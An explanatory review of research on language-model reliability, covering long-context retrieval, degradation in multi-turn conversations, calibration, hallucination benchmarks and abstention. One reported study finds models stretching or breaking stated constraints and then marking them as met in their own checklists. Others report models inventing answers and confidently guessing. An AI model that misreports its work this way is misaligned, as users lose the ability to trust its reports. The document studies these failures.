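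Anthropic claims that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks. The model's window holds one million tokens, so a harness must help by carrying information from one window to the next, and Anthropic does mention that the model uses its own notes. The claim is about the whole system and doesn't show how evenly the model uses a full window.

### The 172-billion-token study

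*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on ordinary questions about documents. The tests processed about 172 billion tokens. To know the right answers in advance, Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. Roig used no language model for writing or grading.

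Some questions could be answered from a single document, and others required counting or comparing across many. A third group asked about people or things that appeared in none of the documents, or about details that a particular document left out. The correct answer to these was that the documents didn't contain the information.

Each model answered eight times at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The results below use each model's best setting, so they somewhat overstate how well the models perform.

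Of the 26 models that ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 25 lost accuracy. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, and the largest was 28.3. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, from 24.8% to 28.6%, and it was so weak at both lengths that the change probably means nothing. Eleven models also ran at 200,000 tokens, including these five:

| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 | At 128,000 | At 200,000 | Invented answers at 32,000 | Invented answers at 200,000 |
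|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 12.2% | 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 17.6% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 71.6% |

(The last two columns give the share of questions about missing information to which the model made up an answer.)

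GLM 4.7 lost less than any other model up to 128,000 tokens, then dropped 26 points by 200,000. So users can't safely extrapolate from a good result at a moderate length, even to lengths the developer officially supports.

Roig attributes much of the loss in accuracy to invented answers. That explanation fits GLM 4.6 but not Llama 3.1 405B, whose accuracy fell by 26.5 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens while its rate of invented answers rose by only 4.1 points. Accuracy fell more on questions that span many documents than on questions about one. At 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy had fallen from 92.9% to 81.7% on single-document questions and from 93.1% to 60.7% on questions across documents.

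At these lengths, models also occasionally got stuck repeating themselves until they hit the output limit, which is a separate problem from overlooking a fact. This happened up to 48 times as often at temperature zero as at temperature one. Many companies set the temperature to zero because they expect more factual answers.

None of the 35 models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and all predate March 2026, so the percentages don't apply to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The study also can't separate the effect of length from that of content, because its longer inputs contain more documents from the same templates, and the model could confuse any added document with the right one.

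### Length or competition

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, a 2025 paper, tried to isolate the effect of length by hiding the extra text from the model. A model receives each token together with its position in the text. The researchers blocked attention to all the filler but still counted it when numbering positions, so relevant parts of the prompt were up to 30,000 positions apart with nothing visible between them. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9%. If length alone causes this drop, every added token does some harm, and tidying up the context can't prevent it.

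Liu tested the opposite idea, that added text hurts only when it competes with the right passage for attention. This fits the theory of attention dilution, in which a single token takes much weight from the others only if its score is high. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of text, asked for the code, and measured the probability that the model gave to the right number. The surroundings varied while the length and the position of the statement stayed the same. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the typical probability at 32,000 tokens compared with that in a short prompt as follows:

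- With neutral text such as random numbers, it was 99.6% as high.
- With the same neutral text hidden from attention, it was 30% as high.
- With statements of the same form about the codes of various things, it was 0.9% as high.

The middle result is a serious problem for the 2025 paper, because hiding the filler greatly reduced performance in a case where leaving it visible did no harm. Liu's explanation is that training never includes a gap of thousands of empty positions, so the method measures the effect of an unfamiliar input along with any effect of length.

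But Liu's results don't fully rule out length as a cause. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the same small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text hidden, and 36.0% with blank space as filler. Liu didn't test longer visible filler on MMLU, so when two larger models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 hidden tokens, the cause could have been the gap, the length or both.

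The case for competition has a bigger weakness, which is that much of the model's loss was unavoidable. Some of the competing statements gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the text, as Liu describes it, marks one of the codes as correct. With one such contradiction, a perfect reader could do no better than give each code a 50% chance. Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than that. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, its average probability (a geometric mean) fell to about 25% of its value in a short prompt. With five contradictions, a perfect reader would give each code a 17% chance, and the model's average fell to about 4% of its short-prompt value.

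Statements about other things, such as the secret code of a mountain, barely reduced accuracy. In contexts without contradictions, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100% for all five models. Liu could check this only up to 2,048 tokens, because every longer context with competing statements happened to contain at least one contradiction. It is therefore still unknown whether models would struggle with thousands of similar statements that a careful reader could tell apart, which is the situation in most real documents.

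MRCR comes closer to that situation, since the order of the eight requests makes the right answer clear. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on short conversations and 36.6% on the longest. Both lengths had eight identical requests, so the number of requests can't explain the drop. The cause must be the length or the growing number of similar exchanges around the requests, and the test doesn't distinguish the two.

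Liu also measured attention directly, in the eight attention heads that focused most on the right statement in a short prompt. These heads gave the statement 51% to 77% of their attention there, depending on the model, but only 17% to 31% when it appeared among competing statements. In 126,473 trials on five models, the share of attention remaining on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while length explained 2% to 8%. The comparison slightly disadvantages length, which varied only from 512 to 2,048 tokens in the main analysis. Liu didn't test whether changing the attention would improve the answers, so the link could be only a correlation. All the models in the retrieval experiment had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

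The experiments support a narrower claim than either paper's title. When small models look up a fact, neutral text barely reduces their performance, at least up to 32,000 tokens, but contradictory text reduces it a lot. Nobody has yet shown how much of the decline in performance on reasoning over long texts comes from length.

### What the rise in scores suggests about the cause

Training seems to explain the improvement in retrieval best. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 3.6 Flash as a development of 3.5 Flash and refers readers to the older model's document for the architecture, yet the newer model's MRCR score at a million tokens is 54.0%, up from 26.6%. OpenAI credits Astra to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't mention a new architecture, though it publishes too little to rule one out. Roig also found that a model's family predicted its resistance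 to inventing answers better than its size did. At 32,000 tokens and its best setting, GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.4% of the questions about missing information, compared with 26.5% for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. This suggests that how a model is trained matters more than size alone.

Astra's 96.3% also means that attention dilution doesn't prevent a model from picking one passage out of a million tokens, even among eight near-copies. The dilution theorem still holds for longer texts, but unless Astra uses something other than ordinary attention, dilution isn't what limits today's best context windows on this task.

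Part of the rise may come from training for the test. OpenAI has published its version of MRCR, and developers can easily generate similar conversations to train on. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because scores also rose on GraphWalks BFS, which is a quite different task, but developers can easily generate examples of that too. A test with a new format and questions that don't reveal what to look for would be more convincing, particularly if someone other than the developers ran it.

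The harness still matters when retrieval improves. Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model, and argues that this matters more than shortening the text. If a company's files contain four versions of a price list, a model with perfect retrieval will find all four but have no way to tell which is current unless the files show it. Search agents also abandoned their searches long before their context windows were full, so they didn't stop for lack of room.

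## Whether models keep track of a conversation

A model can lose track of a conversation that takes up very little of its context window. People seldom put everything they want into their first message, so the model has to combine details from several turns and sometimes abandon a guess it made before it had them all.

### One instruction in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how well models do this. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces. One was a school mathematics problem about a boy called Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The pieces arrived in separate messages, roughly like this:

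1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best. The tested model was not told that more details were coming. The conversation ended when the tested model gave the right answer or the pieces ran out, so it could make several attempts.

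Eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. After the fourth message, though, "three hours" is a sensible answer. If a model gives that answer and is then told about the melting, it should solve the problem again from the start. If it only adjusts its old answer, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them, and arrive at 4.2 hours. That ignores the melting during the extra time, a mistake the model makes because it keeps building on its first answer. This reply is hypothetical, but Laban and colleagues found the same pattern in real conversations. Models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts.

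To check that splitting the instruction hadn't removed any information, the team also gave models all the pieces at once, as a list. Models then kept 95% of the score they had achieved with the original instruction. When the pieces came one per turn, they kept only 61%, which is the 39% average drop the paper is known for. That average covers 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and document summaries.

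The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Each model attempted each instruction ten times. From the ten scores $S$, Laban and colleagues calculated two measures:

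$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Aptitude is $P_{90}$, the 90th percentile score, which only about a tenth of the attempts exceed. Unreliability is the gap between $P_{90}$ and the 10th percentile score, $P_{10}$. Moving from complete instructions to conversations lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. In conversations, good and bad runs of the same instruction were about 50 points apart. The team concluded that models mostly keep their ability but become much less consistent.

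The definitions make that conclusion look stronger than it is. Four of the six tasks score each answer as either right (100) or wrong (0). On those tasks, a model needs only two successes in ten attempts to get an aptitude of 100. If it drops from ten successes to two, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The average score is more informative for someone who will have the conversation only once.

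Making the models less random didn't help much in conversations. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points with complete instructions, but stayed around 30 in conversations. One different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem. But when both models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall, because they could translate each part without changing what they had already written. The loss seems to come much more from details that force a model to rework an earlier answer than from the number of turns.

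Working in steps can help a model. In *FRONTALK*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had models build websites over ten turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 75.0% of the checks this way, compared with 57.2% when it received all the requests at once. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse over ten turns, passing 45.5% compared with 77.5% when it received everything at once. The comparison isn't exact, because the simulated user adapted its requests to the website as the site developed.

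### Missing information or misused information

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (February 2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models on the four right-or-wrong tasks. They put the pieces in a logical order, so a confusing sequence can't explain the losses. They also tested a remedy, with results in the last column.

| Model | Complete instruction | One piece per turn | With a mediator |
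|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(GPT-5.2's four task scores for complete instructions actually average about 91%, which makes little difference to the size of the drop.)

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-4o-mini with complete instructions and worse in conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that such models are perfectly able to do the tasks but don't know what the user wants. They write the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, as a sum over everything the user might intend:

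$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is how well the model carries out intent $I$ once it is clear, and the second is the probability it gives to that intent. If a model solves 95% of the problems it understands but understands only half of them, it will get about 48% right. According to the paper, users leave out so much that the information isn't in the conversation, so a larger model can only make a better guess at what an average user would want. The paper also defends early guessing as a rational result of training that rewards helpful replies and penalises evasive ones.

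This explains the early turns well, but not the final answer. By the last turn the user has revealed every piece, and models do nearly as well with a list of the pieces as with the original instruction. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts by then. To support their claim about scale, they re-analyze the 2025 results and report that performance degrades by about 60% whatever the model's size. But that figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept. The actual loss of 39% is also similar across models, so size alone doesn't seem to help, but this doesn't show that training can't.

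Their remedy, a mediator model, suggests a better version of the argument. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, and the assistant sees only that request. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing a few failed conversations with the complete instructions. One rule is to assume that users aren't satisfied with a solution unless they explicitly approve it. The simulated user rarely objects to a wrong guess and just supplies the next detail, which a model can easily mistake for agreement. Another rule is to use only what the user wrote and ignore the assistant's speculation.

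For GPT-5.2, the mediator recovered 55% of the loss, which was possible only because the conversation contained most of the necessary information. Forgetting doesn't explain the loss well either. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, and a summary raised it to 54.7%.

### Training models on their own single-turn answers

A model that can solve a problem from a list but not from a conversation could be trained on its own answers to the list. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tried this in two stages.

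The researchers first fine-tuned each model on conversations in which the assistant withholds its answer or asks for a specific missing detail, then answers once it has all the information it needs. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems posed in conversation from 44.7% to 55.6%. Models trained only this way tended to withhold answers too often.

In the second stage, two versions of the same model worked on each problem. The teacher saw all the pieces in a list, while the student went through the conversation and produced its own replies. For each token of the final answer, training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This took Llama-3.1-8B to 71.7%, slightly above its original score with the list. When the student's earlier replies came from a fixed collection instead, it reached only 60.0%. Similarly, in earlier work on SCoRe, models trained on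 outdated mistakes failed to learn to correct their new ones.

The recovery rate is the gain from training divided by the original gap between list and conversation. For Phi-4, that is (82.4 − 61.2) / (89.4 − 61.2), or 75%.

| Model | List, before training | Conversation, before | Conversation, after | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 100% |
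| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 82% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 75% |

The user supplied no more information after training than before, so missing information about the user's intent can't explain most of the gap. The architecture didn't change either, so how these models had been trained best explains the failure. Telling a model to wait until it had all the details, or having a judge hold back its early answers, helped little and sometimes made things worse.

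These are small, older models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the test had only about 100 problems. The smallest model's gain also came with a loss of 7.6 points on lists. With 45 to 201 extra examples per task, the models recovered most of their losses on database queries and software commands as well. But the simulated user always provides every detail in the end, which makes waiting a safe strategy. A real user may consider the request complete after the second message. In a small extra test, the user gave wrong numbers and corrected them later, and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as before, though Chen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

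### What a model's own earlier replies do

One comparison in the 2025 paper already suggested that a model's old replies hurt its performance. When the user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of a conversation, GPT-4o scored 76.6%, up from 59.1% without the repetition. It scored 90.9% when it got the same list at the start of a new conversation. The model had the complete list both times, so the 14-point difference must come from the earlier conversation, which included the model's own wrong attempts.

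Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this more directly. In 2,973 finished conversations by five models, they kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, but some effects were much larger. Scores rose by 22.3 points on software commands and fell by 13.3 on programming, where earlier replies probably contained code worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower without its earlier replies.

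On the right-or-wrong tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these answers would probably have changed on a rerun without it. In a sample of 264 conversations, blank replies padded to the original length gained 6.8 points and short ones gained 6.9, so the shorter text wasn't the reason for the gain.

The researchers then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This figure overstates how easy it is to find a harmful reply, because each conversation offered about six chances to find an improvement. When the team reran 60 of the replacements with the strongest effects twice, 43 changed the result in the same direction every time. How recent a reply was didn't predict whether replacing it would help, so a harness can't solve the problem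 by dropping the oldest replies.

A better approach is to find the particular misunderstanding. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that asks when a traveller wants to fly. The traveller answers "Not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records a departure before 6 p.m. Every later detail then narrows down the wrong set of flights. When the traveller rejects the flight the assistant eventually proposes, the rejection indicates that there was a mistake but not where it occurred.

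In a flight search, a system called Loci considers which flights the traveller might want and scores each earlier interpretation of the request by how many plausible flights it excludes. It then keeps a suspect interpretation, deletes it, or asks the traveller to confirm it. In free-form conversations in four domains, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer extra turns after a failure than the best alternative. The method requires a list of everything the user could want, which is available for a flight search but not for a request such as help with a speech.

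### Rules that a model can repeat but doesn't follow

In the experiments so far, users gradually complete a request, but a user may also set out the rules at the start and then keep asking for improvements. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models 38 research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a limit on resources. Over six turns, the user asked the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the constraints.

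The models could do this almost perfectly, since the brief was still in the context window. But many of their proposals no longer followed it. The table gives two judges' estimates of the share of conversations in which a model restated the rules correctly but still stretched or broke at least one.

| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
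| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The levels depend so much on the judge that they mean little by themselves, and Opus 4.6 classed about nine in ten of its cases as stretched rather than broken. But both judges agreed that pressure lowered compliance, and so did human raters, who found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals that models wrote in one go and in 36.6% of those written under pressure. GPT-5.4's compliance hardly changed, however, so its 7.9% isn't an effect of the pressure.

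Forgetting can't explain these results. The model may have given more weight to the latest request than to the brief, but Kruthof leaves the cause open. A good assistant would point out when a request to "add one more component" conflicts with a budget limit. In 282 cases where a commercial model departed from a constraint, it openly renegotiated the constraint only twice. The models also wrote a checklist for their final proposals. In 223 of the 282 cases they marked the constraint as met, and they never marked one as broken.

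Reminding the models of the brief during the conversation helped some of them. The rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. Checking the product itself seems more effective. In the website experiment, models often overwrote features they had built in earlier turns. Wu and colleagues added an agent that opened the site after each turn and tested it against old and new instructions. For the models they tried with this agent, the share of lost features fell from 8–28% to nearly zero. This result supports the view that reliable correction depends on outside feedback, though a website is much easier to test than a research proposal.

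### Newer models

If GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions as OpenAI claims, it should guess less in the early turns, but none of the experiments above tested it.

The most recent independent results on split instructions come from Li and colleagues. When instructions were spread over a conversation instead of given all at once, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 lower, compared with 19.3 for the much older GPT-4o. That is a modest improvement for two years of progress. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2025, when GPT-4o lost about 28 points on the same six kinds of task, because the newer study used temperature zero, limited replies to 1,000 tokens and scored only the last reply.

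Two other benchmarks include newer models but don't isolate the effect of conversation. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best scores, 77.2% with partial credit and 41.1% under strict scoring. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 30.4% under strict scoring. These models evidently omit or get wrong some of what a long dialogue requires, but they might do the same with a single long prompt.

*ToolTurns* (2026) comes closer, because it compares requests at different points in a dialogue. Claude Opus 4.8 handled 74.7% of opening requests correctly and 68.6% of second follow-ups. The longer conversation may not have caused this 6.1-point drop, because the judge didn't see tool results from earlier requests and could mistake correctly reused information for something the model had made up.

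## Whether models know when they do not know

A model that guesses before it has all the details does less harm if it also indicates how sure it is, because the user then knows what to check. Language models have some information about their own uncertainty, but whether their answers express it depends heavily on the model.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a model answers ten questions with 60% confidence in each answer, it is calibrated if six answers are right and overconfident if only three are.

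Even the calibrated model doesn't show the user which four answers are wrong. Another model might give 100% to five answers, all of them right, and 20% to the other five, of which one is right. It is also calibrated and gets six right, but a user who checks the five doubtful answers will find all four errors. To be useful, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which a correct average doesn't guarantee.

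Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that their larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the model first proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that it was true. The estimates improved when the model could look at many of its own attempts first. Attempts that disagree suggest that the model is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday every time. The team also trained models to predict whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This worked fairly well and partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

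Later training can make calibration worse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that training on rewards tends to make models overconfident, while training them to imitate example answers tends to produce calibrated confidence.

An example shows one way this could happen. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. The average pre-training penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when the model gives A a probability of 60%, and it rises to 1.85 at 99%. Reinforcement learning rewards only right answers. At one point per right answer, a model that picks A 60% of the time and B 40% averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while one that always picks A averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is right only 60% of the time.

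Lee's own experiment shows how far recent models' confidence can differ from their accuracy. Three people, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short exam answers about happiness. Six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and state their confidence in each match. Random guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence | Correlation between confidence and being right |
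|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

(The correlations also cover three variants of the task with a different introduction or an extra instruction.)

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, but it was no more confident in its right matches than in its wrong ones, much like a model that always reports 60% confidence. Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were on average more confident when they were wrong. A company that sent only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would miss many of the errors.

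These figures are weak evidence about other tasks. Every model saw the same three texts repeatedly, so a correlation may only mean that the model was more confident about one text than another. Lee also chose the texts because they defy expectations, with the 17-year-old writing the most formal answer. Formal writing often comes from older people, so a model that was well calibrated on ordinary texts could still look badly overconfident on these three.

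### AA-Omniscience

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the company Artificial Analysis, introduced a benchmark of the same name. Its first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from taxation to Python libraries. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses a point for a wrong one, and gets nothing for declining. This scoring avoids the incentive to bluff that Kalai and colleagues found in most other benchmarks.

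Let $C$, $W$, $P$ and $N$ be the percentages of questions that a model answers correctly, answers wrongly, answers in part, and doesn't attempt. The two main measures are

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+N}, \qquad \text{net score} = C - W$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so it can be much higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article on OpenAI's April 2026 model, reports that GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered 37% of all the questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and declined or partly answered the other 6%. Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, was 20.

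For other models, the published results give at least two figures in each row of this table, and the rest can be calculated from them with the same formulas. Because of rounding, some row totals differ from 100 by one point.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Net score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First version, April 2026* | | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
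| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 26 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 33 | 55% | 22% | 22% |
| *Version 1.1, November 2026* | | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Fable 5.1 currently gives the most right answers and Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score. For users, the more practical difference is how far they can trust the answers a model gives. Leaving partial answers aside, Carbon is right on about 93% of the questions it attempts, compared with 76% for Fable 5.1 and 61% for GPT-5.5 on the older questions. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy.

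The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belongs to another Gemini 4 model, Argon. A low rate can mean that a model declines very often. One that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Argon isn't among the top three for net score, so its score can't be above 46. At a 4% hallucination rate, it therefore gets at most about 48% of the questions right and declines or partly answers at least about half. Whether this is good self-knowledge or excessive caution depends on how many of the declined questions it would have got right. Forcing it to guess on those would show which, but the standings don't include such a test.

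Knowing a lot and recognising ignorance are evidently separate abilities. At the benchmark's launch, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate, which the launch article gives as both 26% and 28%. A few days later, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's new model had the highest accuracy so far, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%, which means it answered about 41% of all questions wrongly. A year later, Google's Carbon answered only about 5% wrongly, on a harder set of questions. Its accuracy was only slightly higher, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer instead of guessing. This fits the view that training causes much of the guessing, though a change of architecture could also have contributed.

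Newer models aren't always more cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5, released in July 2026, answered more often when it was uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Its benchmark score still improved by 7 points.

Developers could train a model on the public questions, which made up a tenth of the original set. When Artificial Analysis compared public and private questions for 86 models, the average scores differed by only 0.2 points, so such training doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Developers may also have trained models to decline this style of question in particular, which is harder to rule out.

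The November standings don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua reports in *Anthropic випустила нову модель Claude Fable, яка обійшла GPT-6 Astra* that Fable 5.2 hallucinates less than Anthropic's previous models, but gives no figures. Anthropic's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" in an exercise with biology teams. It overestimated the originality of minor variations on existing work.

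### Long answers with citations

Declining to answer is simple when a question has one short answer, but a reply of several paragraphs may contain dozens of claims, and the model may be reliable on some and unreliable on others. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested such replies with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model generated a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so every conversation had three turns. Each question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

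For the three subjects other than programming, a judging system then checked a sample of the claims:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from the reply, together with the source cited for each.
2. The system searches the web, downloads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and selects the relevant passages.
3. It checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

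For programming, the judge looked for invented packages, imports and functions, and a single one made the whole reply count as a hallucination.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking improved from 53.8% to 38.2%. Search mostly solved the problem of sources that don't exist, but many real sources still didn't support the claims. The rates for questions about research papers show the difference:

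| Model | Source wrong or nonexistent | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

In one case a model cited a real paper on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but wrongly claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper requires answers that don't change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the search tools, because the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. Better tools might fix that part.

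A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't contain it, so these rates don't mean that 60% of what Opus 4.5 writes is false. Few people could cite medical guidelines accurately from memory either. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Judging error could therefore explain small differences between models, but not a drop from 60% to 30%.

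On the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first reply reappeared later, similar to how past errors caused new ones in the adding task. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower. All the models date from 2025.

Fan and colleagues also tested when models decline to answer, using short questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented, and hallucinated more about the obscure ones. Their explanation is that an obscure paper leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, whereas an invented title leaves none. If so, models are least reliable about things that barely appear in their training data. A tester who uses only made-up names will overestimate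 how often a model declines when it does not know the answer.

### Does reasoning training make models less willing to abstain?

Some questions have no answer that more knowledge could supply. In Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, one example is the owner of a dog with a prescription of 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, who asks how much to give her. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, but a model might assume 20 kg and recommend 100 mg. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some rest on false assumptions, some have no known answer, and others lack necessary details. For the last kind, the team took mathematics and science problems and deleted everything before the final question. (Models may also answer questions about an image or file that is missing altogether.)

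To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at abstaining when they should, even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy on answerable questions had improved. Giving them up to 4,096 tokens to think instead of 512 made them more accurate but no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. They often invented details missing from the question and continued from there.

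Tülu 3's developers released a copy of each model after every training stage, which makes it possible to see how each stage affected abstention. Imitating good replies and learning from people's preferences generally improved it, except when the question lacked details. The last stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, then made abstention worse, as one would expect if every training problem has an answer and "I don't know" never earns a reward. Model size made little difference, since Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

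All of these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the result doesn't hold for every newer model. In the experiment with obscure artworks and papers, reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline to answer considerably more often, while DeepSeek's models declined less often with it. Reasoning gives a model a chance to detect its own uncertainty, but training has to reward acting on that uncertainty.

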